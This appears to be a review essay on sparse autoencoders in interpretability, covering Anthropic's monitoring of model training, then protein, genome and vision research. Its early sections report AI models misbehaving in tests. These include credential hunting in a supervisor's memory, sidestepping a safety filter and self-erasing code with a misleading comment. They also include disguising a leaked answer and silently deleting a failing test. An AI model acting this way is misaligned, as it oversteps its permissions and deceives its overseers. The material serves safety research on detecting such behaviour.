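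One use was monitoring. The researchers listed concepts that worried them, including deception, distress and awareness of being tested, and an automated system generated pairs of contrasting texts to find the matching features. They then monitored those features in a fraction of the transcripts from post-training. Because they chose the concepts beforehand, they could have used the same texts to train linear probes. In reinforcement learning, the part of training that rewards good answers, the features for test awareness found real cases in about one in 1,000 transcripts. These cases pointed to several kinds of exercise that made the model suspicious, including problems it had come to think were impossible. But the model usually stated its suspicion, so a search of the transcripts would probably have found most of them.

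The SAE was more useful for investigating single episodes, though it could also mislead. In one test, a software tool returned 492 for a maths problem whose correct answer was 491. Opus 4.6 told the user that the tool had returned 491. Features for bugs and deception were active, so the researchers checked whether the model was lying. They traced the computation with an attribution graph, which maps how features influence one another and the output. The graph showed that the model had worked out 491 while reading the question and used that result instead of the tool's.

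The deception features were partly right. They were active after the model had given the altered number, which suggests that it represented the answer as misleading at that point. Two other methods supported this interpretation. An activation oracle, a copy of the model trained to describe activations in words, mentioned a deceptive response. When the researchers had the model write the user's next message, it produced questions such as "are you sure the output is 491?" This check requires no access to the model's internals. The SAE had correctly pointed to deception but suggested the wrong cause, and the researchers needed a more elaborate tool to correct that mistake.

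In another case, the model refused to help make safety tests more realistic, oddly claiming that this would undermine them. The researchers wondered whether it was hiding its real reason. Features for harmful and deceptive requests were active on the user's message before the model replied, and no new features for concealment or false excuses appeared as it explained itself. Anthropic concluded that the model really had classed the request as harmful. The early features are good evidence for that, but the absence of concealment features is weaker evidence because an SAE can fail to learn a feature.

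A feature for panic and anxiety detected something the text alone did not show. It was active when the model swung back and forth between two answers in obvious distress, but also during many long stretches of reasoning that expressed no distress. Nobody has an independent way to confirm that the feature represented the same thing in both settings.

To suppress the model's awareness of being tested, Anthropic used four steering vectors made from contrasting prompts rather than SAE features. Most of the directions it had tried on Sonnet 4.5 were SAE features.

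### Aggressive actions in Claude Mythos Preview

SAEs had a larger role in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which the company withheld from general release in April because of its hacking ability. The researchers again trained an SAE about two-thirds of the way through the layers of a post-training snapshot. To find the features that mattered for a particular output, they sometimes used gradient attribution, which estimates how much the output would change if a feature were slightly stronger or weaker.

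They also monitored training on a larger scale than before. The system flagged a transcript when the peak activity of one of the chosen features was in the top 1 per cent of a reference set. Claude then sorted the flagged transcripts into groups and discarded those in which the model was only reading or writing fiction about the concept. Researchers read the most worrying groups. They fixed some of the training problems they found, but never rewarded or penalised the model for its feature activity.

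In one flagged episode, the model had to delete some files, but a bug had left it without the deletion tool, so it emptied them instead. The result was acceptable, but a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active while the model was considering this plan. Anthropic worried that rewarding the episode could teach the model to override restrictions that it represented as morally binding. This is one of the better arguments for looking at features, because the transcript alone would have given a reader little reason for concern. A probe for guilt might also have flagged the episode, if somebody had thought to train one for file-handling tasks.

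The researchers then studied cases in which early versions of the model pursued a user's goal too aggressively. In one, a user asked it to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature. The model reported that it lacked the credentials, and the user replied, "But you did it before!" The model then searched the file system for credentials and finally tried to extract them from the live memory of the process supervising it. A feature for security risks activated more strongly as the search continued, and one for unsafe and risky code peaked when the model proposed reading the memory directly. Features for persisting after failure and switching to a fallback method were also active.

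Anthropic took this as a sign that the model represented its actions as risky, but found no clear evidence that it represented them as wrong. In a second case, a safety filter stopped the model from writing a dangerous permission into a script, and the model planned to have the user add it later. Features for evasion, secrecy and policy violation were active, but the activation verbalizer (Anthropic's new name for its activation oracle) described the model as considering the workaround legitimate. The features showed that the model was getting around a check, but not whether it thought doing so was wrong.

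Simpler directions were better than SAE features at explaining what made destructive actions more likely. The researchers cut real coding sessions off just before such an action and had the model continue them many times, while steering it with SAE features, emotion vectors or persona vectors. They made the emotion and persona vectors by contrasting activations on texts that displayed different emotions or personalities. The directions that reliably changed the rate of destructive actions were all emotion or persona vectors. Steering toward calm and contentment made the model deliberate less and take destructive actions more often, while frustration, paranoia and perfectionism had the opposite effect.

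Text search also worked better than the SAE for finding the source of some unwanted behaviours. Anthropic had trouble tracing changes in behaviour to particular features, partly because a feature's effect often changed during post-training. In some cases, searching the training data for key phrases or commands directly turned up examples that had rewarded the behaviour.

### The suppression test

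The most surprising result was that the model searched for credentials much less when the researchers strengthened the "unsafe and risky code" feature. If the feature drives unsafe behaviour, strengthening it should make the model search harder. Instead, the model often stopped, called the task unsafe and refused to continue. Weakening the feature also reduced the searching, but in that case the idea of looking through memory never came up, and the model carried on by ordinary means.

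In some other settings, moderately strengthening the feature increased the bad behaviour, and refusals became the main response only at higher strengths. Anthropic suggested that the feature represents both the risky act and disapproval of it, so that a little steering prompts the act and more steering triggers a refusal. The ten emotion vectors closest to the feature were all negative and intense, with "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged" at the top. This supports the explanation only modestly, because the similarity was just 0.13 on a scale where 1 means an identical direction.

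An auditor therefore can't tell from this feature alone whether a model is about to do something dangerous or refuse, because the feature's label describes what it responds to but not how the model uses it. Turning off features with alarming names also might not make a model safer, since some of them may help it detect danger. A steering vector made from contrasting prompts might have the same double effect, but Anthropic didn't describe comparing the two in this case.

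### Concealment and a missing comparison

In rare cases, early versions of Mythos Preview also hid what they had done. One wrote code that gave it permissions it wasn't supposed to have and was designed to erase itself after running. A comment in the code gave a harmless reason for the clean-up, but features for strategic manipulation and concealment were active as the model wrote and ran the code, which cast doubt on that reason.

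In another case, a database query accidentally showed the model an answer it had been told not to look up. No worrying features were active during the query, which supports the view that it was an accident. Features for cheating became active once the answer appeared. The model then submitted the leaked figure and widened its margin of error to avoid suspicion. It also wrote in its reasoning that the margin should look "tight but not implausibly tight", so anyone reading it could have caught the deception without an SAE.

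Peiris (2026), a cosmologist at Cambridge, noticed in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* that Anthropic had reported results from different tools for different kinds of episode. For the cover-ups, it reported results from SAE features and the activation verbalizer but not from emotion vectors. For cases in which the model cheated on a task after repeated failure, it reported results from emotion vectors but not from SAE features. Peiris proposed running both on the same episodes. If emotion vectors stayed flat during a cover-up while SAE features for concealment were strongly active, that would be strong evidence in favour of SAEs, because a monitor based on emotions would miss some of the most dangerous behaviour. Peiris thought that Anthropic might already have the results.

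In at least one episode, the SAE missed important thoughts the model had about being graded. The model had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its fix broke a sixth test, so it deleted that test's file and didn't mention this in its report. According to the activation verbalizer, about 10 per cent of the tokens involved thoughts about how a grader would react, none of which appeared in the model's writing. The SAE showed features for knowingly breaking a rule, but none about a grader. Anthropic trusted the verbalizer on this point and suspected its SAE was too small to have learned one.

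### What Anthropic used next

Later in 2026, Anthropic relied on other tools. Its *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) describes using trained probes to monitor for concerns chosen beforehand, such as dishonesty and cheating. The researchers ran the probes on every transcript during most of post-training, whereas they had only sampled transcripts from Mythos Preview. They investigated the flagged cases mainly with a natural language autoencoder, a separate tool that describes activations in sentences. The card does not mention SAE features in its account of either step.

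Two later reports followed the same pattern. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, also from June, used three probes made from contrasting prompts to measure the model's awareness of being tested, and also asked the model how likely it was that a transcript came from a test. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 used the natural language autoencoder to look for differences between what the model represented and what it wrote, as the company had done with Claude Opus 5.

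The switch to probes makes sense given how Anthropic had used SAEs for monitoring. Once the researchers had a list of concepts and a way to generate contrasting examples, they could train a detector directly and skip the search for a matching feature. Probes sometimes turn up surprises too. One trained to detect boredom flagged a case in which the model was cheating on a coding task. Replacing SAEs in investigations is a bigger concession, because finding unexpected explanations was what defenders of SAEs thought they did best.

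### Garriga-Alonso's defence

Adrià Garriga-Alonso argued that nobody can fully understand how language models think without finding the concepts they use, and that SAEs are the best attempt so far to find them. This argument doesn't depend on how well SAEs perform in audits today. He admitted that they had not helped his own research, which used small recurrent networks that he could analyse by hand, and he praised probes for detecting strategic lies.

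He acknowledged that SAEs still explain only about 80 per cent of the variation in activations, but pointed out that researchers who trace a computation through SAE features can include the reconstruction error as an extra component. They can then tell how well the features account for the computation by checking how little this component influences the result. This partly answers the worry about gaps in the list, although it doesn't tell an auditor what is missing.

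Garriga-Alonso also thought that SAEs had plenty of room to improve, and that a better theory of how models represent concepts might help a lot. He suggested using earlier tokens to help decide which features should be active, and using reinforcement learning to choose among them. These are reasons to continue the basic research that Google DeepMind had set aside, but they give an auditor little reason to choose an SAE now, since he named no task on which a current one beats a simpler method.

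## The case from biology

Biologists took up SAEs mainly to learn about proteins and genomes. Protein language models predict protein structure and function well enough that they have probably learned regularities nobody has written down. Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025) described their approach in *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology* as "studying the model to study the biology". They noted that people already understand the languages that chatbots model, but that the language of proteins is far more cryptic.

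Many proteins contain motifs, short patterns that evolution has preserved because they help the protein fold, bind or drive a reaction. Many motifs are still unrecorded. Hou, Liu and Shen (2025) pointed out in *MotifAE Reveals Functional Motifs from Protein Language Model* that databases such as ELM list only a few hundred motifs and that finding them by experiment is laborious.

Biology also has better ways to check a feature. Curated databases record which positions in many proteins bind metals or carry out reactions, while no database records where deception occurs in a chatbot's activations. Researchers can also change one of a protein's amino acids, its building blocks, and measure the effect. Even so, a feature that passes such a check may reveal little about mechanism. Adams and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that protein models mostly store recurring motifs and contacts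 between positions, and learn little of the underlying physics.

Claims about SAEs in biology often conflate three achievements: matching what databases already record, improving predictions, and finding something new. The evidence is strong for matching, mixed for prediction, and limited for discovery.

### How InterPLM matches features to known biology

In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) applied SAEs to the smallest version of ESM-2, a protein model from Meta trained to fill in hidden amino acids. This version has six layers, each representing every amino acid in a protein as 320 numbers. They ran five million proteins through the model and trained SAEs with 10,240 features on each layer's activations. For each layer, they tried 20 SAEs with different settings and kept the one whose features best matched known biology.

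They measured the match on 50,000 proteins from Swiss-Prot, an expert-reviewed database. They rescaled each feature to a maximum strength of 1 and counted it as "on" wherever its strength passed a threshold, trying five thresholds. They then compared the positions where the feature was on with the positions that Swiss-Prot labels for each of 433 concepts, including binding sites, motifs and domains (larger sections of a protein that often have their own function).

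The score for each pair of feature and concept was

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

where *P*, the precision, is the share of the feature's "on" positions that carry the label. *R*, the recall, would normally be the share of labelled positions that the feature catches, but that penalises features for being more specific than the database. One feature responds to just two positions in a domain hundreds of amino acids long. It was on in all 45 of the labelled domains in the test and nowhere else, yet its ordinary recall was 0.011, which gives an F1 of about 0.02. Simon and Zou therefore defined recall as the share of labelled domains in which the feature is on at least once, and this feature's F1 rose to 1.

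Simon and Zou counted a feature or neuron as matching a concept when its F1 score was above 0.5 both in the half of the proteins they had used to pick the threshold and in the other half. Up to 2,548 features per layer matched a concept, compared with at most 46 neurons. Those counts exaggerate the difference, because each layer has 32 times as many features as neurons. At most, about 25 per cent of the features in a layer matched, compared with about 14 per cent of the neurons. The number of concepts matched is more informative, at 143 for the features and only 15 for the neurons. When they shuffled the model's weights, no feature matched any concept.

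These results show that a feature is easier to interpret than a single neuron. The comparison did not include linear probes on the raw activations, so it doesn't show that an SAE was needed to find the concepts.

Some features made finer distinctions than Swiss-Prot's labels. In one group of features related to kinases, a large family of enzymes, three responded to different parts of the same binding region. In another group, the labels linked three features to one type of barrel-shaped protein. One feature detected that type almost perfectly, with an F1 of 0.998, while the other two responded to barrel shapes more broadly.

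Fewer than a fifth of the features across all layers matched a Swiss-Prot concept. Simon and Zou also used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to interpret 1,200 features automatically, and the median score on new proteins was 0.72. They gave no baseline, and Claude could see the new proteins' database entries, so some of its success may have come from those entries rather than from its descriptions of the features.

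### Larger models of proteins and DNA

Adams and colleagues studied a version of ESM-2 with 650 million parameters, about 80 times as many as Simon and Zou's model had. They found several features for the alpha helix, a common spiral shape in proteins, rather than one. One feature responded at the start of a helix, and another responded only to helices buried inside the protein. Many other features were specific to a family of related proteins, such as one for the central helix of beta-lactamases, the enzymes that let bacteria resist penicillin.

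In *Sparse autoencoders uncover biologically interpretable features in protein language model representations* (2025), Gujral, Bafna and colleagues used Claude to compare features with what biologists know about each protein. According to MIT News' *Researchers glimpse the inner workings of protein language models*, the features most often corresponded to protein families and to certain functions, including several metabolic processes. The researchers found the features easier to interpret than the model's original neurons.

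Other groups applied SAEs to models that predict a protein's three-dimensional structure. *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (Parsan, Yang and Yang, 2025) trained them on the three-billion-parameter version of ESM-2 that underlies the structure predictor ESMFold. *PairSAE* (Migliorini, Rontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) adapted the method to Boltz-2, which also predicts how strongly a protein binds a small molecule such as a drug. Scored position by position, the Boltz-2 features matched 29 per cent of the annotated concepts, compared with 0.8 per cent for neurons in ESM-2. But Boltz-2's own neurons would have been a fairer baseline. ESM-2 is a different model that works from the sequence alone, so the gap may be due as much to Boltz-2 as to the SAE.

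The best-known work on DNA concerns Evo 2, a model that the Arc Institute trained on genomes from across the tree of life. The interpretability company Goodfire worked with the institute to train SAEs on layer 26 of the model. To find features for a given concept, the researchers looked for features that were unusually active in stretches of DNA containing that concept. They found features for genes, for the boundaries between the coding and non-coding parts of genes, and for mutations that garble the rest of a gene. The features that marked the coding and non-coding parts of human genes also worked on the genome of the woolly mammoth, which was not in Evo 2's training data.

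One feature responds to prophages, which are viruses that have inserted their DNA into a bacterium's genome. It also responds to spacers, the short pieces of viral DNA that bacteria store in a CRISPR array as a record of past infections. The feature still responded when the researchers replaced the spacers with scrambled sequences, so it must have been reacting to the position in the array and not only to the viral DNA. A reader would not expect this from the name "prophage feature".

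*Interpreting Genomic Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders* compares SAE features with Evo 2's raw activations more broadly, using annotations of the human genome. The SAE features were more interpretable in 42 of 55 tests, and the raw activations did at least as well in the other 13.

Some biologists are dissatisfied with ordinary SAE features. Liu, Lei and colleagues (2025) argued in *ProtSAE* that individual features often mix several concepts, which makes them unreliable for interpreting or controlling a model. They therefore used biological annotations during training instead of only afterwards. This may produce cleaner features for known concepts, but it gives up some of the original appeal of SAEs, which was that nobody had to specify the concepts beforehand.

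### Do the features improve predictions?

A feature can match a database annotation perfectly and still add nothing to a prediction, because the model's raw activations already contain the same information. Adams and colleagues tested this by training linear probes on SAE features and on raw ESM-2 activations to predict a protein's local structure, its location in the cell, how much heat it can withstand, and whether hamster cells used in drug manufacturing can produce it. The two kinds of probe performed about equally well, except that the SAE probes were better at predicting local structure in most layers.

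This is a better result than Google DeepMind's, but Google DeepMind limited its sparse probes to at most 50 features, while Adams's could use all of them. The main benefit for Adams and colleagues was being able to inspect the features a probe relied on. The probe for proteins in the cell nucleus gave high weight to features for nuclear localisation signals, the known patterns that direct proteins there. The heat probe relied largely on simple counts of particular amino acids, which may explain why larger protein models are no better at that task.

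Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues (2026), in *LAMBDA*, independently tested Evo 2's prophage feature on 80 bacterial genomes with 386 verified prophages. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the feature scored 0.636, a small neural network they trained on Evo 2's raw activations scored 0.680, and geNomad, the best conventional tool, scored about 0.79. A single feature, learned without labels, came impressively close to a trained classifier. But its signal was clean in some genomes and noisy or misplaced in others, so a microbiologist looking for prophages would do better with geNomad.

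Goodfire itself later predicted the effects of genetic variants by training lightweight classifiers on Evo 2's raw activations. It used interpretability tools to explain the predictions.

### ESMC and the search for enzymes

In January 2026, the company EvolutionaryScale and the research institute Biohub released ESMC-6B, a six-billion-parameter protein model, along with an SAE with 16,384 features. GPT-5 agents had written a biological description of every feature. The developers also published the feature strengths for 6.8 billion proteins, so a biologist could use the features without running the model.

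*Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (Hu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) used sparse autoencoders to classify microbial enzymes by the reactions they speed up. The benchmark had 4,868 proteins in 161 classes, with a fifth held back for testing. A linear classifier given only the list of the 64 most active features in each protein chose the right class 78.9 per cent of the time. Adding how strongly each feature was active raised this to 85.6 per cent. BLASTp, the standard tool for finding similar known proteins, scored 80.5 per cent, and a classifier that used only runs of three amino acids scored 57.3 per cent.

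BLASTp found no match for 12.6 per cent of the test proteins, and these count as failures in its score. When it did find a match, it was right about 92 per cent of the time. The SAE features are therefore most promising as a backup for proteins with no known relatives. For those proteins, the simpler SAE classifier listed the right class among its top five guesses 62.1 per cent of the time.

Hu and colleagues also simulated the discovery of new kinds of enzyme by leaving out one class at a time and predicting which of seven broad groups its members belonged to. Predictions from the SAE features were right in 47.7 per cent of cases, compared with 26.6 per cent for predictions from runs of three amino acids and 14.3 per cent for guessing. The results show that ESMC has learned a lot about enzymes, but they can't show whether the SAE improved the predictions, because neither test included a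 classifier trained on ESMC's raw activations.

Some of the paper's figures also conflict. The simpler SAE classifier's reported top-five accuracy is 88.5 per cent overall but 65.6 per cent on the proteins least similar to the training set. Those proteins reportedly make up 61 per cent of the test set, so even a perfect score on the rest would bring the overall figure to only about 79 per cent.

### Learning from a few measurements

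Measuring how well a protein works is slow and expensive, so protein engineers often have only a few dozen measurements to learn from. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Low-N Protein Function Prediction and Design*, Tsui, Talreja and Aghazadeh (2025) tested whether SAE features help with so little data. They used six existing datasets, covering five proteins, in which laboratories had measured thousands of mutated versions. For each dataset, they adapted ESM-2 to related proteins and trained a separate SAE.

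They then trained linear probes on 8, 24, 96 or 384 measured versions and used the probes to rank versions left out of training. The baselines were probes on ESM-2's raw activations and on its output scores for each amino acid. Some tests used a random selection of versions, while others were deliberately harder, such as training on versions with one or two mutations and testing on versions with more. The SAE probes did best in 58 per cent of all tests.

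The SAE probes usually had only a small advantage over the probes on raw activations. In the random tests with 24 training examples, the correlation between predicted and measured rankings averaged 0.42 for the SAE probes and 0.39 for the raw-activation probes. With 384 examples, the averages were 0.67 and 0.66. The largest gain with 24 examples was on green fluorescent protein, where the SAE probe scored 0.38 and the raw-activation probe 0.26. The probe on ESM-2's output scores beat both, at 0.43. The SAE did not help when ESM-2 itself predicted poorly, as it did when the researchers trained on versions worse than the natural protein and tested on better ones.

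This is still some of the better evidence for SAEs as predictors, because the comparison included the same model's raw activations. Sparse features may make it easier to learn from very few examples. An engineer would have to decide whether an average gain of about 0.03 justifies training an SAE for each protein.

### Steering the design of new proteins

Simon and Zou used a simple pattern to show that features can influence which amino acids a model proposes. Collagen, the main protein in skin and tendons, has the amino acid glycine at every third position. When they strengthened features for this pattern at one glycine, the model became more likely to predict another glycine three positions later. When they strengthened features for glycine in general, only the prediction at that same position changed. This control suggests that the first group of features represented the repeating pattern.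 Simon and Zou acknowledged that steering glycine might not revolutionise protein engineering, and they did not compare SAE steering with another way of controlling the model.

Tsui and colleagues tried something closer to practical design. They took the features that their 24-example probes had found most predictive, strengthened them and had ESM-2 produce new versions of each protein. For comparison, they used the probes on raw activations and output scores to guide a step-by-step search for good mutations, and they also made random mutations. Each method produced 50 designs per dataset. SAE steering produced the best single design in five of the six datasets and tied for best in the other.

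For five datasets, a neural network trained on the laboratory measurements estimated how well the designs would work. In the sixth, a laboratory had already measured every combination of amino acids at four positions in a bacterial protein that binds antibodies, so Tsui and colleagues could look up the true values. Higher values mean stronger performance:

| Method | Average of all designs | Average of the best tenth | Best design |
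|---|---|---|---|
| SAE steering | 0.67 | 2.70 | 3.89 |
| Search guided by raw activations | 0.08 | 0.81 | 1.69 |
| Search guided by output scores | 0.15 | 1.13 | 1.69 |
| Random mutations | 0.33 | 2.27 | 3.61 |

SAE steering performed best on every measure, but random mutation beat both of the other guided methods and produced a design nearly as good as SAE steering's best. The large advantage over ESM-2 is therefore partly due to how badly the alternatives performed. SAE steering's higher average is stronger evidence than its best design, which can depend on a single lucky mutation.

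SAE steering is one of many options for protein designers. *Steering Generative Models for Protein Design* (Stocco, Garibbo and Ferruz, 2025) reviews methods that range from retraining a model to changing how it samples sequences. It cites Parsan's team, which used SAE features to push ESMFold's predicted structures toward more water-repelling surfaces, and Boxó and colleagues, who steered a model toward more active versions of a starch-digesting enzyme. Its conclusion highlights achievements such as brighter fluorescent proteins and strong binders to a cancer target, all of which came from retraining the model on feedback.

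### What gene-expression models had not learned

The most sobering result from within biology concerns two models of gene activity, Geneformer and scGPT. Each learned from measurements of gene activity in about 30 million individual cells. In *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, Kendiukhov (2026) trained SAEs on every layer of both models and obtained more than 107,000 features.

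Many of the features looked meaningful. Kendiukhov took the 20 genes that activated each feature most and searched five databases for gene groups that overlapped with them more than chance would predict. About 52 per cent of Geneformer's features and 31 per cent of scGPT's matched at least one group. Requiring only one significant match is a looser standard than InterPLM's. Some features also affected the model's output in the expected way. When Kendiukhov switched off 50 well-annotated features in Geneformer, one at a time, predictions for genes related to the feature typically changed more than twice as much as those for other genes.

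Kendiukhov then tested whether the models had learned which genes control which others, or only which genes tend to be active together. Transcription factors are proteins that turn other genes up or down, and biologists know many of their targets. He used existing experiments in which researchers had suppressed one gene at a time, including the genes for 48 transcription factors. If Geneformer had learned what a factor controls, suppressing that factor should produce a specific response in features related to its targets. This happened for only 3 of the 48.

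The first SAEs were trained on data from a single line of leukaemia cells, which might have been too narrow. Kendiukhov repeated the test with cells from several tissues, and the number rose only to 5. He concluded that the limitation is in the model, not the SAE. The second test makes narrow training data an unlikely explanation, but the SAEs also did not reproduce 15 to 23 per cent of the variation in Geneformer's activations, and that remainder could contain some knowledge of gene control.

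If Kendiukhov is right, studying the model can reveal only so much about the biology, because even a better SAE can't recover causes that the model never learned. The result also shows why matching annotations is weak evidence of deeper understanding, since Geneformer's features matched well-known pathways but still failed the test of cause and effect.

### Have SAEs found new biology?

The strongest candidates for discoveries come from features that seem to activate on the wrong proteins. One of InterPLM's features responds to the Nudix box, a motif found in a family of enzymes, but it was also strongly active in one protein for which Swiss-Prot lists no such motif. Simon and Zou found the motif recorded for that protein in another database, InterPro. They found a similar omission for a domain that cuts other proteins. In both cases the feature had exposed a gap in one database, but biologists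 already had the missing information.

In a third example, a feature responds near the places where certain bacterial enzymes bind a sugar compound and magnesium. Only one of the proteins that Simon and Zou examined had those binding sites labelled, so they used its labels to propose sites in the others. They noted that this new, specific hypothesis still needed validation.

An unexpected signal often has a more ordinary explanation than a missing label. Lindsey and colleagues reviewed 305 regions that DNA models had flagged as prophages but that were not listed in the reference data. They judged 22 to be likely prophages and 92 to be possible ones. The other 191 showed only weak signs of a virus or were probably something else, such as other pieces of DNA that move between bacteria. The flags came from many models, not specifically from SAE features, but anyone who treats a feature's apparent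 errors as discoveries faces the same problem.

Some unexplained features predict real properties of proteins. Adams and colleagues found that a feature that responds mainly to long runs of the amino acid alanine helped predict which proteins sit in cell membranes, and nobody knows why. They suggested that the cause could be biased data, a flaw in the SAE or the model, or an undiscovered mechanism. They also argued that the SAE would have provided a strong hypothesis about the signals that send proteins to the nucleus if biologists had not already known about them. That is plausible, but recognising a known signal among the top features is easier than picking out an unknown one.

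Migliorini and colleagues found that 291 of 16,384 SAE features could account for about half the variation in Boltz-2's predictions of binding strength. Because these are predictions and not measurements, the features may help explain the model without revealing anything about real binding. Hu and colleagues listed 169,859 groups of uncharacterised proteins that may be enzymes, but they selected the groups by searching database descriptions for keywords, without using SAE features.

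Existing laboratory data provide a stronger check. *Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* reports that when a mutation silences features at more positions in a protein, the protein tends to lose more function in experiments. The SAE was not trained on those experiments. This links the features to a measured effect, although the study used only features already matched to known annotations.

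None of these studies reports what would count as a full discovery, in which researchers use a feature to form a new hypothesis and then confirm it with a new experiment. Adams and colleagues called testing the unexplained features a key next step. Gujral told MIT News that when the models get much more powerful, "you could learn more biology than you already know". The proposed sugar-binding sites are specific enough to test now. A laboratory could change the amino acids that the feature highlights and measure whether the enzyme still binds the sugar.

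## The case from vision and applied machine learning

Vision researchers can often see what an SAE feature responds to by collecting the images that activate it most, or by shading the parts of a picture where it is active. Readers can judge the result without a written description. The alternatives to SAEs are also weaker in vision. In a language model, a plain instruction is one of the strongest alternatives to an SAE feature, but many image models can't follow instructions. DINOv2, a widely used image encoder, turns a picture into vectors and takes no text input. CLIP, another encoder, can compare a picture with a caption but can't follow an instruction such as "ignore blue feathers". Image generators do take prompts, but prompting is a poor safeguard against forbidden pictures because the person writing the prompt may be trying to get one.

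*Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) tested SAEs on image encoders, chatbots that accept pictures, and image generators. Linear probes, steering vectors and further training also work on such models, but only some vision studies compare SAEs with these methods.

### Image encoders

Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, used SAEs to propose explanations of an encoder's output and then test them. The encoders they studied cut each picture into square patches and compute an activation for every patch, much as a language model does for every token. Stevens and colleagues trained an SAE with 24,576 features on a late layer of CLIP. A user highlights some patches, and the software shows the features most active there, each as a set of example images.

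A classifier built on CLIP labelled a photograph as a blue jay. The researchers selected the bird's wing, where the most active feature was one for blue feathers. When they turned it down, the label changed to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue. They also suppressed a sand feature in DINOv2. A linear classifier that labels each patch of the image then changed the sand's label to "earth, ground" or "water", and its labels for the rest of the picture hardly changed. The method adds the SAE's reconstruction error back to the altered activation, so that error alone can't explain a new label.

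Stevens and colleagues also compared CLIP, which learned from captioned pictures, with DINOv2, which learned from pictures alone. One CLIP feature responded to Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the paving pattern of Copacabana Beach, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentinian flag. The closest DINOv2 feature also responded to the Brazilian pictures, but the training pictures that activated it most showed lamps. The researchers concluded that CLIP had learned more abstract concepts from the captions.

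That is plausible, but they found these features by hand, and an SAE can miss a concept that the encoder represents. A linear probe for Brazilian scenes on DINOv2's raw activations would have better tested whether the concept was absent. The suppression tests were also mostly individual examples. They show that a feature can control a label, but not how reliably, or whether a steering vector made from pictures of blue and grey birds would work as well.

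Pach and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, tried to measure how focused each feature is on one thing. Their monosemanticity score is the average similarity between pairs of images, as judged by DINOv2, with more weight given to pairs in which both images strongly activate the feature. To check the score, they showed people the top 16 images for each of two features and asked which set looked more focused. Across 1,000 such questions, the majority answer agreed with the score 79 per cent of the time. Agreement rose from 56 per cent when the two features' scores were nearly equal to 94 per cent when they were furthest apart.

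The best original neuron in each CLIP layer scored 0.01, while the best SAE features scored between 0.57 and 1. Even when the SAE had no more features than the layer had neurons, about 90 per cent of its features scored higher than the original neurons. But part of this gap arises because the score rescales each neuron's activity to run from 0 to 1. An ordinary neuron is rarely at its minimum, so almost every image has some weight in its score. An SAE feature is exactly zero on most images, so its score depends on only a few.

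Pach and colleagues also used the features to steer LLaVA, a chatbot that receives pictures through CLIP. They gave it a blank white image and asked for a short love poem. As they turned up a pencil feature in CLIP, the poem took on more pencil imagery until it was only about pencils. Turning down a knife feature made LLaVA stop mentioning the knives in a photograph, though it still described the strawberries and the cutting board.

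They then measured the effect of steering for 1,000 features, using CLIP to compare LLaVA's one-word description of the white image with the pictures that most activated each feature. Steering raised the average similarity from 0.212 to 0.259. Pictures paired with their correct names average 0.283, so steering closed about two-thirds of the gap. These experiments show that the features influence what LLaVA writes, but not that an SAE is the best way to steer it, since LLaVA follows written instructions and the researchers could have asked it for a poem about pencils.

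### Do the features match human concepts?

In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) tested vision SAEs on photographs of birds that people had already labelled with attributes such as the colour and pattern of each body part. For each attribute, they looked for up to three SAE features that were together active on the pictures with that attribute, and they trained a linear probe on the vision encoder's raw output for comparison. All four types of SAE scored well below the probes, so the encoder held information that no group of three or fewer features captured.

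They also tested whether the features responded to the attribute itself or to something that usually accompanied it. An image generator changed one attribute at a time, such as turning a plain breast into a spotted one, and kept the rest of the bird and the background the same. The matching features should then switch on or off. Trained SAEs often passed this test, while an untrained SAE and random activity scored close to zero, which is good evidence that training finds real visual concepts. With TopK SAEs, however, larger dictionaries matched the labels better but responded less reliably to the edits, so some of the extra matches were probably coincidences.

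In the same study, the monosemanticity score, averaged over all features, barely distinguished trained SAEs from an untrained one or from random activity. Pach and colleagues designed the score for individual features, and their user study still supports using it to rank them, but a high average is weak evidence that an SAE has learned anything.

Looking at example images can be inconclusive as well. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared SAEs trained on four CLIP layers with SAEs of the same design with random weights. In two layers, some trained features had clearer themes, but many in the other two were ambiguous, and the difference from the random SAEs was not always sharp.

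In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues adapted automated interpretation to images. One model captioned small sections of each image, and a language model worked from the captions. The researchers tested 27 combinations of SAE, encoder and dataset. Every SAE reproduced at least 89 per cent of the variation in the encoder's output, but the average interpretability score ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. This score did not correlate strongly with the monosemanticity score or with any standard measure of SAE quality.

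The low scores partly reflect the experiment's design. The captions lose visual detail, and some of the SAEs were hardly sparse, with half of their features active at a time. The check against human judgement used only 16 people and two features, and its correlation of 0.62 could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.13 to 0.87. The disagreement between the measures is still a problem, because the choice of SAE depends on which measure one trusts.

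Probes also did better on some tasks in particle physics. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) reports that a linear probe predicted errors in the model's reconstructed angles with an AUROC of 0.925, while no single SAE feature passed the researchers' tests for that task. The researchers had expected the probe to predict better than any one feature. The SAE did find separate features for "clean" and "auxiliary" activity, which principal component analysis (PCA), an older statistical method, merged into one direction.

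### Archetypal SAEs

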